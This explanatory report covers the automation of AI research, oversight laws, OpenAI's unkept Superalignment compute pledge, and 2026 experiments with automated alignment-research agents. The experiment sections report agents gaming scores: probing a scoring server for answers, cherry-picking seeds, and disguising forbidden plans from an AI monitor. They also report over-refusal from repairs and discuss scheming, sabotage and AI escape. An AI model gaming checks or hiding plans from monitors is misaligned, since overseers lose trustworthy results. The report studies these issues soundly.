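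Mowshowitz supports the principles but doubts they would be effective. He can't see how to write a risk-report requirement that a reluctant company couldn't game. He agrees with Amodei that states should remain free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that a company that follows the rules should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Other critics want much more, including Congressman Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders, who have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

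### Which limits outsiders could enforce

The instruments differ most in what happens after an outsider finds a problem.

| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | What outsiders can enforce | What the company still decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | In force | Reports on internal risk, and the company's own framework | How strict the framework is |
| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Published frameworks and quick incident reports | Which research decisions need a person |
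| EU AI Act | In force | Risk assessment and incident reports for models on the EU market | The pace of research, and much of its internal use |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Nothing in court | Whether and how to comply |
| Embedded evaluators | Working at Anthropic; first phase at OpenAI | Nothing directly, but they can publish findings | Whether to act on them |
| Amodei's law | Proposal | Waiting periods, safety thresholds and blocks on training | Most day-to-day research decisions |

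Under SB 53, California could enforce a ban on AI systems editing their own monitoring only against companies that had put the ban in their frameworks. METR could discover a violation at Anthropic and publish it, provided the details fell outside the redaction categories. Amodei's proposed law might stop the next training run if the violation showed an unacceptable risk, but his outline doesn't require companies to adopt the ban.

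No instrument in the table requires comprehension audits or a stated ratio of human review to automated work. A legislature could add such a duty without deciding how fast AI should advance. For example, it could require companies to publish a list of research decisions reserved for people and let evaluators check a random sample of those decisions.

### The case against mandatory disclosure

Suppose a company discovers a way to train coding agents that cuts its research time by a third. If the law requires the company to explain publicly why its progress sped up, competitors at home and abroad can copy the method. A rule meant to help governments manage an acceleration would then spread it to other companies, and the company would lose the reward for its discovery. McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's assessment on similar grounds.

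Companies could report how much their research has sped up without revealing how they did it. Knowing the share of research done by AI would not help a competitor much. But predicting whether the acceleration will continue requires knowing its cause, which is often what a company most wants to hide. A person familiar with the talks between companies and evaluators told Reuters, in the report carried by NDTV, that the same information can be valuable intellectual property and relevant to a model's risks.

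Confidential reporting only partly resolves the conflict between oversight and trade secrecy. SB 53 lets companies redact trade secrets from published documents, but they must describe what they removed as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years. Confidential reports to a government also create a theft risk, because a single office might hold the research secrets of every leading company. Anthropic withholds its models' design from METR partly because evaluators may also work for competitors, although Clubic reports that Anthropic will generally try to share the design when the stakes justify it and the disclosure has internal approval.

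When evidence is confidential, the public also has to rely on whoever saw it. METR's review of the automated research section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not examine whether Anthropic was right to keep the evidence private. Under the October terms, METR can at least challenge redactions in public. A regulator could also give a second evaluator the same unredacted evidence without showing it the first evaluator's conclusions. If the two disagreed about whether research was likely to keep accelerating, the public would learn how uncertain the finding was without the method being revealed to rivals.

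## Directing automated research toward safety

Reviews, limits and waiting periods hold automated research back until people can check it. A company can also assign AI systems to safety research, so that faster research produces better protection as well as more capable models. This plan assumes that AI labour will be plentiful, that some of it can do useful safety work before AI systems become too dangerous, and that people can put the results to use in time.

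### The case, premise by premise

The first premise is the easiest to accept. The estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers may be ten times too high, but even two million would far outnumber any human safety team. In an essay on automating alignment research, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith contrasts this supply with human researchers, who are slow and scarce. If AI labour speeds up capabilities research while safety still depends on those few people, they will probably run out of time unless safety turns out to need little work or companies hold their models back.

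For the second premise, Carlsmith borrows the idea of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) from Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI. This is an AI system that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. Building one should be no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people could build an aligned superintelligence unaided, they could also build an alignment MVP and use it to finish the job faster. If they couldn't, they might still be able to build the MVP. Carlsmith notes that people already expect capabilities research to go this way, with researchers first automating their work and the automated researchers then building superintelligence.

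An alignment MVP could arrive too late, though Carlsmith expects that any AI able to escape human control could also do top-level alignment research, partly because a rogue system would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. His argument is less convincing for agents that spread by hacking. The botnet Amodei fears would need great skill at breaking into computers, but not the judgement to run a research programme. Companies may also automate hacking first, because software can check whether a break-in worked. However, some safety work doesn't require an alignment MVP. Models can already search code for security holes, and Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for defending against other AI that people build carelessly or use maliciously.

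A model capable of doing alignment research may still fail to do it. Alignment is a young field, so there are few good examples to train on and few experts to give feedback. Someone also has to build the tools and training tasks. A scheming model, which hides its aims from its developers, might hold back its best ideas or sabotage the research.

The third premise is the weakest. A company could have an excellent automated researcher but give it too little time or computing power, or ignore its findings. Carlsmith considers such failures extremely serious and has no clever answer, so he wants companies to restrain capabilities as well. *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?* questions whether a company could get the time. It argues that racing to automate AI research makes sense only for a company that expects to gain a lead, and that a large lead is unlikely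 while everyone else is racing too. This is a strong objection to relying on one careful company, but it would be weaker if a law slowed all the leading companies together.

### OpenAI's 2023 plan

The plan applies differential technological development, an idea the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. It means speeding up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones. Chan and colleagues, in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, give the example of AI that predicts when and how someone might attack with biological weapons. Automated research would leave defenders better prepared at any given level of threat if such forecasting is easier to automate than weapons development, but could do net harm if it is harder. Some tools can be used for both attack and defense, such as a system that finds software flaws, which helps defenders only if they can repair the flaws before attackers exploit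 them.

OpenAI started a programme based on this idea on 5 July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) set the goal of solving superintelligence alignment within four years. A new team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, planned to first build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and then run it on vast amounts of computing power.

To align this first researcher, the team planned to use AI systems to help judge work that people find hard to evaluate. The team would also automate the search for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in a model's internals, and would deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods caught them. In the AXRP interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said he especially wanted to hire machine-learning researchers and engineers who had done little alignment work before.

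OpenAI promised "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over the four years. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) reports that six people familiar with the team's work said it never got close to this amount. Managers routinely refused its requests for extra processors. A 2026 New Yorker investigation, as relayed by Tech Brew, put the team's share at around 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

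In May 2024, Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI said it was spreading the work across the company, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions about the pledge.

The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the shortage of computing power had held back its more ambitious ideas. Because OpenAI never tried automated alignment research with the promised resources, the episode is poor evidence about whether it works and much better evidence about whether companies keep voluntary promises. The team also depended on Sutskever as its one senior ally. Kahn's sources said that once he was gone, nobody on the team had the standing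 to win arguments over computing power.

Nobody had defined the pledge either. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or very little until the last year. Even under the generous reading, the team's share would shrink as the company's computing power grew, because the amount was fixed in July 2023. Suppose a company has 100 units of computing power in the first year and triples its total every year. Twenty units a year would be 20% of the total in the first year, 6.7% in the second, 2.2% in the third and 0.7% in the fourth. Five units a year would fall from 5% to under 0.2%.

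### Ways to steer compute and labour

Because AI labour runs on computers, a company that reserves computing power for safety also reserves part of its research workforce. On the estimate of 20 million AI researchers at OpenAI, 1% of the company's output would equal the work of 200,000 researchers. Safety teams also need computers to train and test experimental models, so the actual number would be much smaller. Still, a team of 25 people would struggle to direct even a thousand AI researchers, so reserved computing power is of little use without people to choose the questions and judge the answers.

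A better pledge than OpenAI's would commit a share of current computing power to safety research, recalculated every quarter, on hardware as good as other teams get. It would also let an outsider check the accounts. The AI Futures Project has suggested a 25% share as part of a possible law.

The two companies' recent statements are less specific. *ChatGPT Turns 4*, in The Free Press Journal, describes OpenAI's November statement on limiting superintelligence but gives no share of computing power for safety. The check that Anthropic dropped from METR's assessment could have supplied a figure for that company. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in thezvi, includes a list of complaints about Anthropic by a critic, Nathan Calvin. One complaint is about massive internal computing spending on faster AI research, but the list gives no figure for it.

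Companies have been more specific about staff. Anthropic moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work, mainly from the teams for reinforcement learning, pretraining and running models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company paused 25% of its production engineering projects during a security sprint and had the engineers use AI models to secure its systems, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

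These moves partly answer another doubt in *Does Anthropic shorten timelines, by working on automatic AI research?*, that a company would find it awkward to give all its capabilities researchers harmless work. But much of the new work is security, which suits engineers with no background in alignment. A company might not be able to move them as easily to studying a model's goals.

A company can also give its safety teams a new model before anyone else. Anthropic's 14-day rule does this by exempting safety and security work, although Mynavi News reports that the exemption covers only models Anthropic has confirmed as safe for internal use. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model.

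The exemption gives safety teams only a short head start. If the previous model does research at 80% of the new one's speed, as in the earlier example, capabilities teams using it for the 14 days do as much as they would in 11.2 days with the new model. Safety teams therefore gain less than three days on them, compared with 18 in a 90-day wait. The gain is larger if the new model can do safety work that the old one couldn't do at all. But the exemption gives safety work to the model that people have studied least, so an older model should check anything important that the new model produces.

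Another approach is to turn safety problems into tasks with clear scores. Agents make fast progress when software can grade each attempt, as they did when Anthropic asked them to speed up training code. A safety version could build on OpenAI's 2023 plan. Researchers could train 100 small models, give 50 of them a hidden fault, and ask agents to build a detector. The score would be the share of models the detector sorts correctly, including models the agents have never seen. Agents could then try thousands of designs without waiting for a person to judge each one.

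A high score would show that a detector finds planted faults, which may differ from the faults that arise in ordinary training. Agents may also find shortcuts, such as recognising traces of the planting process. Some problems don't fit this format. Carlsmith separates empirical alignment research, which resembles normal science, from conceptual research, which people can assess mainly by thinking about it. He would automate the empirical part first and use it to build and test better ways of judging the rest. Such experiments have begun, but people still dispute how far to trust the results.

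Outside funders can pay for shared tests, public datasets and researchers who don't depend on a company. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, a philanthropic funder, has offered a prize of $5 million to $20 million for helping AI companies inspect each other, according to thezvi's *AI #189*. The prize supports verification, not automated safety research. Thezvi also reports that Anthropic has contributed 5% in stock to a public benefit fund, but doesn't specify how much of it is for safety research.

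Such sums are small compared with company spending. Calvin's list puts Anthropic's deals for computing power at $500 billion, and $20 million is 0.004% of that. Outside funders also can't buy access to an unreleased model unless the company agrees. Their money is probably most useful for creating scored tasks that every company can use, since companies could use one good set of tests to direct far more AI labour than the funders could pay for.

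### Why safety may gain less from automation

If AI speeds up safety and capabilities research equally, the balance between them stays the same. But AI may help one more than the other. Let $p$ be the share of the work that a company automates and $s$ the factor by which that part speeds up. If the rest takes as long as before, Amdahl's law gives

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p)+p/s}$$

If AI makes automated work ten times faster, and a company can automate 80% of capabilities research but only 50% of safety research, capabilities research will move about 3.6 times as fast as before and safety research about 1.8 times as fast. The 80% and 50% are assumptions, since nobody has measured these shares.

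Suppose a new model and the safety work for it each used to take 12 months. With these speed-ups, the model is ready after 3.4 months and the safety work after 6.6. The safety work now finishes more than three months after the model, even though safety research is nearly twice as fast as before. For both to finish at the same time again, the company would have to slow capabilities research by about half or, if twice the resources produce twice the work, double the resources for safety.

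The table shows how the result changes with other assumptions.

| Share of work automated | Automated part 3 times faster | 10 times faster | Takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 65% | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
| 80% | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 5.3 | 10.0 |

Faster models alone would not close the gap between safety and capabilities research. If automated work took no time, safety research would only double its pace, while capabilities research would move five times as fast. Raising the share of safety work that AI can do, which is the purpose of scored tasks, would help more. If that share reached 65%, safety research would move 2.4 times as fast, even with models that are only ten times faster.

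The main reason to expect a lower share for safety is that progress in safety is harder to measure. Chan and colleagues point out that models may try to hide misbehaviour, which makes it hard to know whether safety is improving. A higher score on a hard capabilities test usually means progress, but a fall in detected misbehaviour could mean either that the model behaves better or that it hides its misbehaviour better, and a person may have to work out which.

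There are also reasons to expect a smaller difference. Carlsmith notes that difficulty judging AI work can slow capabilities research too. Capabilities research also has to wait for long training runs, whereas safety researchers can do much of their work on existing models. If waiting for training runs slows capabilities research more than the need for human judgement slows safety research, safety could even gain more from automation.

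Companies could collect the evidence to settle this. Chan and colleagues recommend testing models separately on safety and capabilities tasks, and asking staff in both areas how much AI speeds them up. Staff tend to overestimate the speedup in surveys, but comparing the two teams' answers would still be informative if both overestimate by a similar factor. A randomised trial, in which some researchers work with AI and others without it, would be more reliable but take far more effort.

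### When safety work makes models more capable

All of these ways to steer research depend on telling safety work from capabilities work. Some cases are clear, such as protecting a model from theft (safety) or making a training run cheaper (capabilities), but a lot of research is both. A coding model that follows instructions closely is less likely to delete the wrong files, and it is also a better product. The first part of OpenAI's 2023 plan, using AI to help judge work that people find hard to grade, also serves both purposes. It can help a company catch more bad answers, but it can also let the company train models on difficult tasks for which it previously had no score.

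Anthropic itself decides what qualifies for its 14-day exemption. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Amodei's essay suggests that an evaluator could decide this instead. But an evaluator would need a firmer basis for judging than the name of the team that did the work.

One possible test of whether work is safety research starts by asking researchers to name the danger it is supposed to reduce and say how they would notice an improvement. They could then train two small models that differ only in the new method, and compare them on that danger and on general ability. One measure of general ability is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text, which OpenAI now favours as a basis for capability thresholds. If the method greatly improves general ability and barely reduces the danger, it is capabilities work, even if the company calls it safety work. Results from small models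 can be misleading, and many methods will both improve general ability and reduce the danger.

During a waiting period, asking where the results go may be more practical. Researchers could use the new model freely if their results aren't used to train future models or added to the tools that capabilities teams use until the wait ends. An evaluator could check much of this from computer logs without guessing anyone's motives. The table applies both questions to some examples.

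| Work with the new model | Danger it reduces | Effect on future models | Under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding holes in the company's network | Theft of the model | None | Go ahead |
| Testing whether monitors catch sabotage | Hidden sabotage | None, if the transcripts stay out of training | Go ahead |
| Removing training tasks that reward cheating | Reward hacking | More honest and more capable | Prepare now, use after the wait |
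| Teaching models to follow long instructions | Unintended actions | More useful | Wait |
| Making training runs cheaper | None | More capable | Wait |

The rule would delay some valuable safety work. Anthropic is now revising its reinforcement-learning environments and pretraining data to improve alignment, according to Mynavi News, and the results of such work help only if they are used in training. A 14-day delay would do little harm, but a 90-day delay could leave a known fault in place for another model generation. An evaluator could allow exceptions for specific faults. The rule also can't stop researchers from remembering what they learned from the new model and using it in other projects.

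One advantage of the overlap is that customers pay for some safety work. A company will try to stop its coding agent from deleting files even if nobody reserves computing power for safety. Carlsmith similarly expects heavy investment in judging AI work wherever the difficulty of judging it holds back profitable automation, though he warns that this investment may come too late if companies automate AI research before other fields. Resources reserved for safety are therefore likely to do the most good on problems that customers rarely notice, such as detecting a model that behaves well only while someone is watching.

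## Experiments with automated alignment researchers

An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and assesses alignment experiments with little human direction. In 2026, Anthropic published three experiments in which such agents did well on problems that software could score. Agents failed when a Princeton-led team gave them open research questions with no score to improve.

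### Repairing a fault from one example

Anthropic's first agent, published in March, repairs faults that someone has already noticed. It starts from a single example of bad behaviour, such as a model abandoning a correct answer when the user objects (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026, *A3*).

The agent guesses what triggered the failure and writes variations on that guess. For each variation, it generates 20 requests that should trigger the failure and 20 similar ones that should not. It tests them on the model and uses the results to choose the next variations. After ten rounds, it has 50 to 60 variations. It sets aside some of the most unusual ones for a final test and trains the model on most of the others, mixed with ordinary training data. If the model still fails too often, or now refuses harmless requests, the agent changes the mix and trains it again.

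Zhang and colleagues tested A3 on sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong), political one-sidedness, and jailbreaks that combine several tricks to get a harmful answer. They wanted a failure rate below 5% while losing no more than one point on tests of general ability. On Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, A3 came close to the target failure rate for sycophancy, failing on 5.3% of the unusual requests it had kept back. On a sycophancy benchmark by other researchers, the failure rate fell from 68% to 42%. The two tests measure somewhat different things, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on a test written by the agent that also wrote the training data.

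A3 helped Llama-3.1-8B much less, lowering its failure rate by a little over two points. Llama lost other abilities so easily that the agent used ordinary data for 85% of the training. A fixed recipe tuned for Qwen did far worse, cutting Llama's score on a knowledge test from 46% to 12%, so the agent's adjustments were useful for Llama too. Zhang and colleagues compared A3 with simpler recipes, not with human researchers.

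### A weak teacher and a strong student

In April, Anthropic asked its agents to improve weak-to-strong supervision, in which a weaker model trains a stronger one, and let them choose their own methods (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*). The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI's Superalignment team had worked on the same problem.

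In the main task, a model reads two chatbot replies and predicts which one people preferred. A teacher model with half a billion parameters (adjustable numerical settings) labels the training examples, making many mistakes, and a student model with four billion parameters learns from those labels. If the student copies the mistakes, it ends up no better than its teacher. The aim is to train the student to use its greater knowledge to predict correctly where the teacher was wrong.

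Wen and colleagues measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{weak baseline}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak baseline}}$$

The weak baseline is the teacher's own score, and the strong ceiling is the student's score after training on correct labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 75% recovers 15 of the 20 points, for a PGR of 0.75.

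Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days. In the example, students with these scores would be right 64.6% and 79.4% of the time. The agents worked for about 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000 in model use and computing, or $22 an hour.

The agents were not clearly cheaper than people. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in a later study, two people working eight hours a day for seven days would cost $16,800, not counting computing. The agents made much more progress for similar money, but they put in about seven times as many hours, and they were free to invent methods while the people tuned existing ones. The result is good evidence that agents can search a problem like this thoroughly, but we don't know what two people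 would have found with the same freedom and several more weeks.

Each of the nine agents worked in an isolated workspace but shared its findings and code with the others. Wen and colleagues gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that they still reached a PGR almost three times the human result. Requiring a fixed sequence of steps also hurt performance, because it stopped agents from trying a small test before committing to a full experiment.

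Some of the successful methods came from directions that the researchers had expected to fail. One kept only the half of the training examples whose labels best matched how the student groups similar texts, and scored 0.75. Wen and colleagues could still understand such methods, and check them in far less time than they would have needed to invent them.

### How the agents gamed the score

The automated researchers also tried several forms of reward hacking, looking for ways to score well without solving the problem.

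On a set of mathematics problems, one agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and told the student to pick that answer. On coding problems, where the student had to judge whether a program was right, agents ran the programs to get the answer. They also worked out which programs came from the same AI model and which of those models made more mistakes. These shortcuts raise the PGR but don't show how to learn from a weak teacher.

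Other tricks exploited the scoring system. The agents could not see the correct answers, but they could send predictions to a scoring server as often as they liked. Each question had two possible answers, so an agent could change one prediction, resubmit everything and learn the right answer from whether the score rose. Agents did this for the five questions they were least sure about.

The agents also trained the same method many times with different random starting values and kept the highest-scoring version. If chance typically moves a score by 0.02 up or down, the best of 20 runs will look nearly 0.04 better than the method really is. In one extreme case, an agent used the highest-scoring model to train the next one and repeated the process.

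The researchers had not predicted any of these hacks, and when they closed one loophole, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten over hundreds of hours. Anthropic reports that the team detected the hacks and disqualified those entries, but the team may have missed others.

In mathematics and coding, some methods exploited patterns in the data. They also did well on the harder questions held out for testing, which had the same patterns, so that test alone would not have exposed them. Wen and colleagues therefore ran the search on the chat task, which was harder to game, and used mathematics and coding only to check the finished methods.

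### From the chat task to other tasks and a production model

These checks are more informative than the headline score of 0.97, because unlimited submissions had let the agents practise on the chat test. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, still about double what people had achieved there. The second method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on coding. It relied on the student's untrained guesses, which were much poorer for code. The researchers could adjust settings for the new tasks but not change the methods.

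Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 using its production training systems. The score rose by half a point, which could easily be due to chance. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had scored 0.78. The method requires the larger model to have clear preferences between two replies before training, and its preferences on production data were too weak. Wen and colleagues suspect that they drew out the preferences poorly, since they tried only one simple way of asking. The study contains no evidence that the agents' methods work on large models, though a single failed attempt can't show that they don't.

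### Ten failures and many attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner), Anthropic's August study, had agents train small open models to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, one at a time. It gave the agents several scores to raise at once, which makes a trick that raises only one score less useful. Each behaviour also had a test that the agents never saw.

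| Failure | What the model does wrong | Hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | Longer conversations with false premises |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request in disguise | A new family of attacks |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in data it reads | Agents that use tools |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | New text-adventure games |
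| Deception | Says what it knows is false when under pressure | New reasons to deceive |
| Hallucination | Makes claims its source doesn't support | Checking summaries |
| Social bias | Lets a person's group shape what it writes | Stories about other occupations |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or misuses personal information | Cases under EU privacy law |
| Reward hacking | Exploits a stand-in for the real goal | Choices between points and ethics in games |
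| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | Science questions |

Four AI "librarians" first surveyed earlier research on the failure. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, chose a method, and wrote a short paper describing it before testing it, so it could not later change its reasoning to fit the score. A separate AI monitor read the code and rejected any method that used test questions or copied answers from a stronger model. The agent then trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one processor, and a separate program scored it.

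For each benchmark, the score was the share of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result that the method closed. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of three to five such scores. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and 10% on a third, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

$$(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$$

If a method fails to improve even one benchmark, its total is zero.

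The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the highest-scoring method also beat the untrained model on the hidden test. The selected methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large.

Using several benchmarks proved essential. When a team of agents tried to raise its score on only one prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection tests, the same method closed 2% of the gap on one and made the model 12% worse on the other. Three similar teams working on jailbreaks got much the same result.

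Chen and colleagues also used Petri, an open-source tool in which one AI model invents scenarios, talks to the model under test, and scores its worst behaviour from 1 (safe) to 10. The chosen methods improved these scores for almost every failure. The score fell from 8.7 to 2.1 for prompt injection, but only from 7.5 to 5.7 for deception. The deception score moved about 28% of the way to the safest score, although the agents had closed more than 80% of the gap on the deception benchmarks. An average method from the deception run did about as well in the audit as the winning method. Much of the later improvement in benchmark scores may have had little effect on how the model behaved in new situations, though this comparison covered only four methods for each of two failures.

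### What the repairs cost in ability

All ten chosen methods made the models worse at following precise instructions, and five of them lowered scores by 9.5 to 12 points. A method failed the capability check only if the model's scores fell below the original model's by more than chance could explain given the small number of test questions, which in practice meant a drop of about 11 to 13 points. Anthropic wrote that the methods worked "without degrading capabilities", but *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a version of the paper with a narrower title, says that they "largely" preserve ability, which is closer to the evidence.

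In larger experiments, agents often reduced a model's bad behaviour by making it less useful. Twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour together in a model with 32 billion parameters. Their best acceptable method scored about 22 on a 100-point scale. Another scored 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. Excessive refusal was a reason for 69 of the 73 rejections. Without a check set up in advance, the agents' highest-scoring solution would have been a much less helpful model.

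This work also needed far more computing power. Twelve agents with eight processors each use about 16,000 processor-hours in a week, whereas 150 half-hour trials on a small model use 75. Agents can try hundreds of ideas only if each trial needs little computing power, but some failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who had worked on technical AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and each researcher had up to eight hours per idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

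However, the researchers only wrote proposals. Chen and colleagues implemented each one as described, and the researchers never saw their scores or got a second try. On three of the seven failures, no human proposal both scored above zero and passed the capability check. A researcher who had seen such a result might have fixed the proposal by changing one setting, as the agents could.

The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 methods were equally good and chance typically moved each score by three points, the highest score would overstate its method's quality by about eight points. The error is probably smaller because the real methods differed in quality, but the human ideas did not benefit from repeated attempts in this way.

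The most striking comparison was for deception, where the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs and people closed 20%. The human average includes all six researchers' ideas, while the agents' average includes only the best method from each run. Anthropic also reports that Claude's best method did "20% better" than the best human proposal. Whether that means 20 percentage points or 1.2 times as well, the best human idea must have closed roughly 62% to 71% of the gap. The agents still did better, but their lead over the best human idea was much smaller than the difference between the averages.

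That human idea and the agents' best method were both based on training the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The agents' advantage here probably came mostly from testing and refining, since they generally kept to known approaches. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods used one published technique. Giving agents a human idea to start from did not improve their results.

Chen and colleagues conclude that people should choose the benchmarks, agents should search for promising methods, and people should then refine those methods. The low cost of agents makes this attractive. Five agents working for 48 hours cost $960 in model use, at about $4 an hour each, while a researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours. The $960 doesn't include the cost of processors.

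### Cheating in the August study

After the runs, another AI monitor read the records of all 1,601 methods, including the agents' reasoning, and found cheating attempts in 39 of them (2.4%). In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In ten, agents wrote training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight they tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some attempts fit more than one group. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its failure, and Chen and colleagues did not select any of them as a final method.

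The rules had removed some of the opportunities to cheat that agents exploited in April. Agents now submitted a trained model instead of a list of answers, so they could not discover the answers by changing one prediction at a time. But the 2.4% figure includes only the cheating that the monitor caught. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such plans in its reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

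### A weaker model trains a stronger one

Anthropic also ran a test closer to the intended use of automated alignment research. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 could write training data but not change the training method. In 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions and closed 65% of the safety gap as measured by Petri, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best solution used only about 2,400 training examples.

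This is a much better result than the April trial on Sonnet 4, likely in part because the agent searched on the large model directly instead of carrying over a method from small ones. But Petri's scores both guided the search and measured the result, so the final figure is not an independent test. Anthropic's normal training also has to prepare a model for far more than these ten failures, and nobody checked whether the agent's repairs would survive further reinforcement learning. The two models were only two points apart on Epoch AI's capabilities index, so the experiment provides little evidence about a successor far more capable than its trainer.

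### Research questions without a score

All of these agents knew at every step whether they were getting closer to the goal. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed that advantage in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents tried to answer the questions without seeing the papers, and the papers' original authors graded the results.

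One question, from a team that included UK AI Security Institute staff, was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a tabular model was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 for model use, plus money for processors.

The agents did the engineering without help, except for one software fault that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed computers and ran hundreds of experiments. The original authors thought that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own and found a few minor results interesting. But they gave the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

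The main problem was that the agents gave up too soon when an idea didn't work. They began with their most ambitious hypotheses and tested them on small or artificial datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed, which the reviewer called "a huge leap". Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

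Feedback from AI reviewers did not help the agents much. The reviewers raised many of the objections that the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have redesigned the experiments. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer. Their final papers also exceeded the conference's page limit.

Kirgis and colleagues found no significant reward hacking. The agents gave up attractive claims when the evidence went against them and supplied code to reproduce their results. These results differ sharply from April's, perhaps because there was no number that an agent could raise by cheating. But an honest agent can still reach an unjustified conclusion, and a monitor that looks for cheating would not catch it.

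Both studies used Opus 4.8, so the model doesn't explain why these results differ from Anthropic's August results. One plausible explanation is that these agents had no score and had to judge their own progress, which the August agents mostly didn't need to do. The standard was also much higher, because these agents had to match work that had taken researchers months, while the August agents had to beat proposals that took up to eight hours to write. Nobody has yet given people and agents the same open question and the same amount of time.

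Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers also had their own ideas about how to answer the questions and knew that an AI system had written the work. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own agent software and saw nearly all the same failures, so a fault in the original software is unlikely to explain them. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may do better.

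*Aligning Autoresearch* (30 October 2026) found a similar division of labour when people direct research agents to create benchmarks, with people still playing a pivotal role, especially in coming up with ideas. It also introduced HackBench, which tests whether agents can locate reward hacks, and found that current agents don't do this well enough. This result is relevant to the August study, which relied on AI monitors to find cheating, but the tasks differ, so it doesn't show that those monitors missed much.

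## Whether automated safety research can be trusted

Agents can now raise a safety score quickly, but a high score is useful only if someone can tell what it means. Much alignment research has no score, and a mistake in it could lead a company to release a dangerous model. Whether people should trust automated safety research therefore depends largely on how well they can check it, with or without help from other AI systems.

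### How automated alignment research could fail

Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, divides the main dangers into failures of evaluation, scheming, and shortages of time and other resources.

Evaluation can fail through sycophancy or reward hacking even if the AI system has no hidden aims. Sometimes reviewers don't know how to interpret a result.

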